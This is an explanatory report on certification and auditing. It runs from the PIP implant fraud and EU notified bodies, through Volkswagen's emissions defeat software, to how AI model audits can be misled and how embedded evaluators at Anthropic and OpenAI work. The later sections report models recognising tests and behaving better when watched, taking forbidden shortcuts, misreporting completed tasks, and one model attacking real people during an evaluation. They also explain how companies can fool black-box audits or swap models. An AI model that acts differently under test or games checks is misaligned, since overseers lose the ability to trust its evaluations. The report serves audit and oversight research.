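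French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in two days in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports that the implants had been rupturing at an abnormal rate. TÜV argued in court that the rate was about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and that officials saw an increase only in late 2009. If so, incident reports gave little warning for about seven years. Chemical testing would have revealed the fraud much sooner. If half of the implants contained the wrong gel, testing five at random would have missed the fraud only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

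### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. The German courts referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine products or read business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

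National courts disagreed. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that before this ruling, a commercial court in Toulon had held TÜV liable, but every German court to consider the question had cleared it. A French appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation ordered a new hearing in 2018. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable, in February of that year. In May, the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, from September 2006 onward.

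In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was liable, but found that the Paris court had set the start of that liability too late to fit its own findings. Gel purchases were already too low before 2006, in accounts the auditors had access to, and this alone could have justified a surprise visit. The Cour de cassation sent the question of the date, which concerned one distributor's claim, to another court. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation (2023) criticised an appeal court for setting the date too early. That court had held TÜV liable from April 2001, before the fraud began, although it had itself found that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004.

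TÜV has maintained that it could not have discovered the fraud by carrying out the tasks the law gave notified bodies, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. A lawyer for the victims estimated that there were 400,000 worldwide and that compensation could total €6 billion. The Paris court's provisional awards were typically €3,000 for the violation of a patient's right to health and €3,000 for anxiety.

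A duty that depends on evidence is weaker for a certifier that looks at less, because it will find less. The French ruling reduces this problem by counting as evidence anything in the records the auditors could see, whether or not they understood it, but it does not help with records that an auditor never asks for.

### What changed for medical devices

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made these visits compulsory but required only one every five years. Several of the regulation's rules correspond closely to what went wrong at PIP.

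| What happened at PIP | Rule in the Medical Devices Regulation |
|---|---|
| PIP knew when auditors were coming | Yearly surveillance, plus an unannounced audit at least every five years |
| TÜV did not have implants examined | Auditors test samples from the factory or the market |
| Purchases of approved gel did not match output | For the highest-risk devices, auditors test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare quantities bought with quantities made |
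| Auditors grew close to the company | A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row |

PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so even the minimum of one surprise visit every five years would have led to at least one during the fraud. Testing samples is also a strong defence against this kind of fraud, because a large share of the implants contained the wrong gel. It is a weaker defence against rare manufacturing faults, which small samples can easily miss.

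The EU also changed how notified bodies are designated. National authorities used to assess them alone. Because a certificate from any notified body is valid in every member state, one lenient authority could affect patients across the EU. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have joined these assessments. The Medical Devices Regulation then required every notified body to apply for a new designation under stricter rules on staff, expertise and independence.

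The number of bodies certifying medical devices fell from about 80 at the time of the scandal to fewer than 60 by the late 2010s. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, only 20 were designated under it. The number had recovered to about 50 by 2025. Tighter standards explain only part of the fall, since Brexit removed the British bodies and others chose not to reapply.

Manufacturers had to wait for certificates under the new regulation. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures. The EU feared shortages of devices, so in 2023 it extended the deadline for replacing many old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Stricter designation may well have raised the average quality of assessors, but it also kept devices approved under the old rules on sale for longer.

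### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as "high-risk". The first is AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, where EU law already requires a third-party check of the product. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control. Most systems in this second group need no outside check.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
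|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or courts | The provider itself |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

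The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that a public authority replaces the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system. The software that New York requires employers to get audited would count as high-risk in Europe, but its maker could assess it without a notified body.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. For biometric systems, harmonised standards therefore both define good practice and determine whether an outsider has to check it.

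For AI in medical devices, the notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to the assessment it already does, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second procedure. The hospital's triage tool would probably follow this route, because software that helps decide who needs urgent treatment is very likely a medical device that needs a notified body. Emergency triage is also on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, for which suppliers can normally assess themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that when both routes could apply, the law covering the product determines the procedure.

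The Omnibus also clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the law covering the product allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can keep that option by also applying standards that cover all the AI requirements. Machinery now has a separate arrangement, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

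### What is in the file

The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system. The documentation must describe the system's purpose and design, where the training data came from, how the provider tested the system and with what results, how people can oversee it, and what risks remain. It must also include the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Small companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

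The triage tool's supplier would have to support its claim that the tool misses fewer than 2% of urgent patients with signed and dated test reports. It would also have to describe the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant to be used on. The notified body could object if the test cases all came from one hospital or included too few urgent cases to support the 2% figure.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the notified body reviews the technical documentation and also gets full access to the training and test data where this is relevant and necessary. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and must run suitable tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the system fails the assessment because of its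 training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

These rights are stronger than those most outside evaluators of AI have had. A notified body can also keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate, which no platform auditor can do. But TÜV had extensive powers at PIP and did not use them. Most of the powers in Annex VII depend on the notified body deciding that it needs them, so a body that accepts the provider's tests too readily will never reach the later steps.

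Annex VII also does not mention unannounced visits, one of the main lessons of the implant case. It requires periodic audits and allows further tests during them. The Medical Devices Regulation still requires surprise visits for medical AI, but not for a biometric system that isn't part of a medical device. At a software company, auditors making a surprise visit would have to check different things, such as whether customers are using the same version as the one in the file. They could do this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two versions.

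### Where the system stands in late 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one aim was to give companies the standards and guidelines they need before the requirements begin.

Systems on the market before those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

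In July 2026 the European Union cited delays to both the harmonised standards and the national authorities that oversee assessment. VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, refers to a conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, that is still a draft. Without harmonised standards or a substitute, providers of biometric systems will need notified bodies to assess their systems, and those bodies will have no settled criteria.

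Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must publish and update a list of notified bodies, but there seems to be no published total of bodies designated for AI. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that must designate these bodies. It raises the possibility of bottlenecks for medical devices like those of 2021.

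The Omnibus tries to avoid this by letting existing notified bodies for medical devices and similar products also assess AI. They can do so if the authority that designated them has already checked their independence and knowledge of AI. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but they can reuse existing documents, and in some sectors a single application will cover both the AI Act and the sector's own product law.

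### Old institutions and changing products

Using existing notified bodies saves a lot of time. They already have procedures, insurance, supervision and customers, and a member state can withdraw their designation. Many have worked with software in medical devices for years. *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, includes BSI, which also certifies AI management systems.

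Expertise is harder to transfer. An engineer who can judge whether a pacemaker's battery will last may not be able to tell whether a language model's test questions leaked into its training data. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, but notified bodies have to compete with AI companies for those people.

The Omnibus makes gaps in expertise easier to see by dividing designations into codes. Some codes describe the product or use, and others describe the technology, such as image processing, generative AI or "emerging" systems including agents. A body that assesses the triage tool would need the codes for medical devices and generative AI, so a body with experience only of X-ray software could not automatically take on a chatbot. However, a code does not show how well the authority that granted it tested the body's knowledge.

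Frequent updates are the bigger difficulty. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. The triage tool's supplier might state in its file that it will retrain the tool every three months on recent cases, and release each new version only if it misses no more than 2% of urgent patients in a fixed test. The notified body would then approve this update procedure as well as the original tool.

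This works best for small, predictable updates. A new language model with different abilities and faults is much harder to plan for. The supplier could also end up tuning the tool to the fixed test, and a vague plan could allow almost any change under the exception. A lot therefore depends on how precise notified bodies require these plans to be.

The triage tool's supplier also rents its language model and may not control when the model changes. The Act requires a written agreement in which the model's owner specifies the information and technical access it will provide, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaching this requirement. The agreement could require the owner to notify the supplier before any update. A small supplier may struggle to get such terms from a much larger AI company, though the threat of fines should help.

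After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit the plan to their product, but notified bodies will find plans harder to compare.

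Like the rupture reports at PIP, monitoring reveals only the harm that somebody notices and attributes to the product. If the triage tool wrongly tells a patient to wait and the patient deteriorates at home, the hospital may never connect the two events. A better monitoring plan would have the hospital follow up a random sample of patients whom the tool judged non-urgent. The supplier could then estimate the miss rate in real use, and the notified body could compare it with the figure in the file.

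## Products that recognise a test, from diesel cars to AI models

The European checks on breast implants and medical software assume that the product in use matches the one described in the manufacturer's file. PIP had to hide the wrong gel from visiting auditors, whereas Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions whenever an official test began. An AI model can also do better in tests than in use, even if nobody designed it to.

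### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Official emissions tests take place in a laboratory. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The pattern lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes a test easy to tell from ordinary driving.

In a notice of violation in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests using clues that included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls properly. At other times it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the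 lungs and help to form smog.

The laboratory figures were accurate because the cars did emit that little during the tests, so better instruments or more repetitions would not have exposed the fraud.

### What researchers found on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use the results to argue for cleaner diesels in Europe.

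Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the measurements in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove the Volkswagen Passat nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
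|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on rural hills |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in a California state laboratory but not on the road. The BMW stayed close to the limit in ordinary driving, which showed that a diesel could do so and made it unlikely that the portable instruments were at fault. Three cars are a very small sample, but chance could hardly explain gaps this large.

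The road tests did not reveal the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator tested some of the repaired cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the software only in September 2015, 16 months after the researchers published their results, and after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

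### How regulators changed the tests

Within days of announcing the violation, EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under conditions they could not predict. The EU had been preparing an on-road test since 2011 and made it binding for new types of car in September 2017. Each car carries portable instruments on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving.

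Traffic, weather and hills make road results less repeatable than laboratory results, so the EU set a looser limit for road tests. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU cut the road limit to about 1.4 times the laboratory limit in 2020 and has tightened it further since. It also kept the laboratory test, which is better for comparing two cars. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

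### Two ways a test of AI can mislead

A company can deceive an auditor by providing a different model from the one its customers use. Uber did something similar to city inspectors. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber's Greyball software picked out users who were probably officials and showed them a version of the app in which they could not get a ride. Someone has to decide to deceive inspectors in this way, and usually has to keep it secret.

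Customers can also end up with a different model from the one tested without any such plan. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from unnamed models. The version Meta had released for general use later came 32nd. Meta had described the first version as experimental in its announcement, but people who saw only the ranking could easily have missed this.

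The other problem is evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. The model may behave differently for the auditor and the customer even if both have exactly the same version. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Training data include many descriptions of AI tests, and developers often train models on tasks that resemble tests, so a model can learn what a test looks like and which answers testers prefer.

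An auditor can rule out a switch by confirming that the same model ran in both the tests and real use, but this does not address evaluation awareness. If the results differ, the auditor may not know at first which problem is the cause, just as the West Virginia researchers could not tell a defect from a fraud.

### How recognition distorts a failure rate

Suppose a model fails in 2% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and never fails those. It can fail only in the remaining 10%, so its failure rate in testing is 2% of 10%, or 0.2%. A thousand tests would produce about 2 failures instead of 20.

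If f is the failure rate in real use, r is the share of tests the model recognises and n is the number of tests, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ = (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

| Share of tests recognised | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | About 1 in 600 million |
| 50% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

With no failures in 1,000 tests, the 3/n rule from Singapore's pilot would give an upper bound of 0.3%, far below the true 2%. Running more tests would make the estimate more misleading, because it would look precise but still be only a tenth of the true rate. With 20 failures in 10,000 tests, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

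An auditor who knew which tests the model had recognised could discard them. That would leave 2 failures in 100 tests, which gives the right rate of 2%, though with a wide interval of about 0.2% to 7%. But the auditor would need a reliable sign of recognition, which models often provided until recently by mentioning the test in their written reasoning.

### How often models suspect a test

During a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret without the same rate for real use. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, it would be suspicious but unable to tell tests from real use.

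OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports such a comparison for an older model, GPT-5.2. The model could clearly distinguish tests from real conversations, at least when asked whether a conversation came from an evaluation. It classed almost 100% of the cases in traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

A model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what the model has recognised. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published evidence of this in *User awareness in frontier models*. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied whether models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. They put together 280 identities, 70 each of well-known people in AI, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They presented these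 identities to two Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes the logged-in user's email address in the model's context. The tasks, such as grading an answer, had nothing to do with the user.

The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had just said it would fell by 1.4 percentage points, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. But the effect was much larger for some individuals, such as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic and for whom confidence fell by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment, and think it was almost certainly an accident of training.

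The researchers then compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell's identity and to ordinary Gmail addresses. Stated confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The user's identity appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces but in less than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, even though their behaviour still shifted.

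The study mostly measured what models predicted about themselves and how they graded, so it does not show that a model would hide a dangerous ability from a known auditor. Still, auditors often use their own names and work email addresses. Using ordinary customer accounts for part of the work would be an easy precaution.

UK AISI's own measurements suggest the same. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

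### What changes when a model recognises a test

A model can recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would if it were not being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance". This is the property an auditor needs, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

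Experiments have given conflicting results on how far current models can recognise a test and adapt to it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

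In a smaller experiment, a model did behave better when told it was being tested, as auditors fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to an agent behaviour benchmark. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result, which came from a few days' work on a single task, very tentative. It may also be more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

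Anthropic has looked inside Mythos 5.2 for evidence that recognising a test affects what the model does. According to cheema, the company found signs in 43% of the model's audit transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the published results for the effect.

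Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cyber security evaluation by UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

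### What black-box audits cannot rule out

A black-box auditor, like a laboratory measuring exhaust, can observe only what a product puts out. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), Le Merrer and Trédan compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of who they are but blames their shoes. They prove that a single user who asks for the reason behind one decision cannot tell a true explanation from an invented one. Users who compare explanations have a better chance of noticing contradictions.

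An auditor checking whether a lender's model approves men and women at the same rate might choose each question based on earlier answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024) that this works no better than asking about people at random if the lender manipulates the audit and its model is flexible enough to fit any data. Such a model's answers about some applicants place no limit on how it treats the rest. Modern models are very flexible, so choosing questions carefully gives little protection against a company determined to cheat.

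Information that the company lacks is more useful to an auditor. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who already knows the correct answers for some cases. A company that alters its answers to look fair will get some of those cases wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation. They also show that a public dataset does not work, because the company can prepare for it. The hospital's past triage cases would therefore be more useful to an auditor if the hospital had never published them.

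Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue more broadly in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only query a system have to find failures by trial and error, cannot examine its parts separately, and learn little about why it failed. Auditors with access to the weights can search for failures much more efficiently and retrain the model to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts did not bring out. The paper also calls for extensive access to information beyond the model itself, and suggests protecting trade secrets through controlled remote access, secure rooms and legal duties like those of financial auditors.

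The diesel case only partly supports them. The West Virginia researchers detected Volkswagen's excess emissions without seeing its software, because they measured the cars in ordinary driving conditions. Laboratory testers had the same black-box access but missed the fraud. However, the researchers could not prove what caused the gap between road and laboratory emissions, and a regulator with the power to block sales needed more than a year to get the answer from the company.

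### Sampling real use

Examining a model's real conversations is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road with instruments in the boot. If the auditor draws the sample and the company cannot filter it first, the sample shows how often the model fails in current use. The main drawbacks are the intrusion on users' privacy and the work of judging a very large number of conversations.

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports a disagreement about how to audit models that may recognise a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and must find a way to sample the model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by human review of random conversations, because such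 review does not reveal new problems before they happen.

OpenAI's deployment simulation partly answers Steinhardt. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, from users who allowed this use. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, though some were much further off. The method would also have caught, before release, an unfamiliar fault in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

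But Steinhardt's objection still applies to rare failures and new uses. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also cannot show what people will attempt with a much more capable model. Chiodo is right that an auditor needs evidence from real use to know the current failure rate, but somebody must still search deliberately for dangers that have not yet appeared.

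Outside auditors usually cannot get the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For three of the models, the predicted failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones, which is close enough to tell a common fault from a rare one. The errors were about 37 times larger for faults linked to agents' work, such as misreporting which tasks were complete, because WildChat contains few conversations involving such work. An auditor of coding agents would therefore still depend on the developer for data.

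### Inspecting the model's internals

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for patterns of activity linked to tests, suppress them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

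This is evidence that recognising the test had made the model look better than it was, but it is not proof, because suppressing a feature can disrupt other things the model does. The method also doesn't show how often the model would fail in real use, and researchers can suppress only the features they have found.

Inspecting a car's software is easier than inspecting a language model. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) analysed about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating mechanism in more than 400. The rule for detecting a test was written in the code. Nobody writes such a rule into a language model, and whatever the model has learned about tests is spread across billions of numbers, called weights. The auditor therefore needs the weights or a secure way to work on them, a lot of computing power and scarce specialists, and the developer has to accept some risk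 of a leak.

### Proving which model ran

A customer who suspects a switch can start with a statistical test. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's original weights, and found measurable differences in eleven of the services. The test needed only about ten answers per prompt on average, so it costs little, but it requires trustworthy answers from the original model. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a service may have compressed the model to save money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on a model's text can miss subtle substitutions.

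Cryptography can provide much stronger evidence. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal on the weights that the auditor examined. For each answer, it can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that they generated the answer. The proof covers only the calculation it describes, so the company could still change the filters or hidden instructions around the model unless the commitment includes them.

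Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, which is far too slow to repeat for every message from a much larger model. Spot checks would reduce the computing time. If a company used another model for 5% of its answers, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), provided the company had to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor would check.

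Secure hardware is faster. A secure chip can sign a statement of which model and software it loaded. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests on one such Nvidia chip. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the hardware.

Either method could show the hospital that the model behind its triage tool is the one an auditor examined. The same sealed model could still recognise 90% of the auditor's tests, so the hospital would also need evidence from its own patients.

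## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

If an evaluator can only test a finished model, the model may recognise the tests. Working inside the company also lets an evaluator read internal records, interview staff and examine models before their release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements of this kind, on quite different terms.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them, made the case for working inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the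 model alone cannot reveal gaps in those procedures. Apollo Research was seeking this kind of work at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier developer. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company is careless.

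| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and word probabilities, and a little internal information | One AI system | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, internal safety documents, and interviews across several departments | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
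| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | The whole company | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

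At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.

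A conclusion at AAL-3 is highly likely to be true, but a very sceptical reader would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such readers, and its conclusions should hold even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China might require this level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that in the past year have built a system no more than three months behind the best. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

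They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

### What the two companies agreed to

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment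 and work in Anthropic's offices.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and assess whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice such attempts.

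Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
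| People and time | Six staff, ongoing | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None, but OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
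| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR published its first major assessment on 5 November, a week after its staff finished work at Anthropic, so any delay was short.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the dangers of internal use are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. If Transluce finds a problem in an unreleased model, its public report cannot include it, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee.

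In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive, and Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access.

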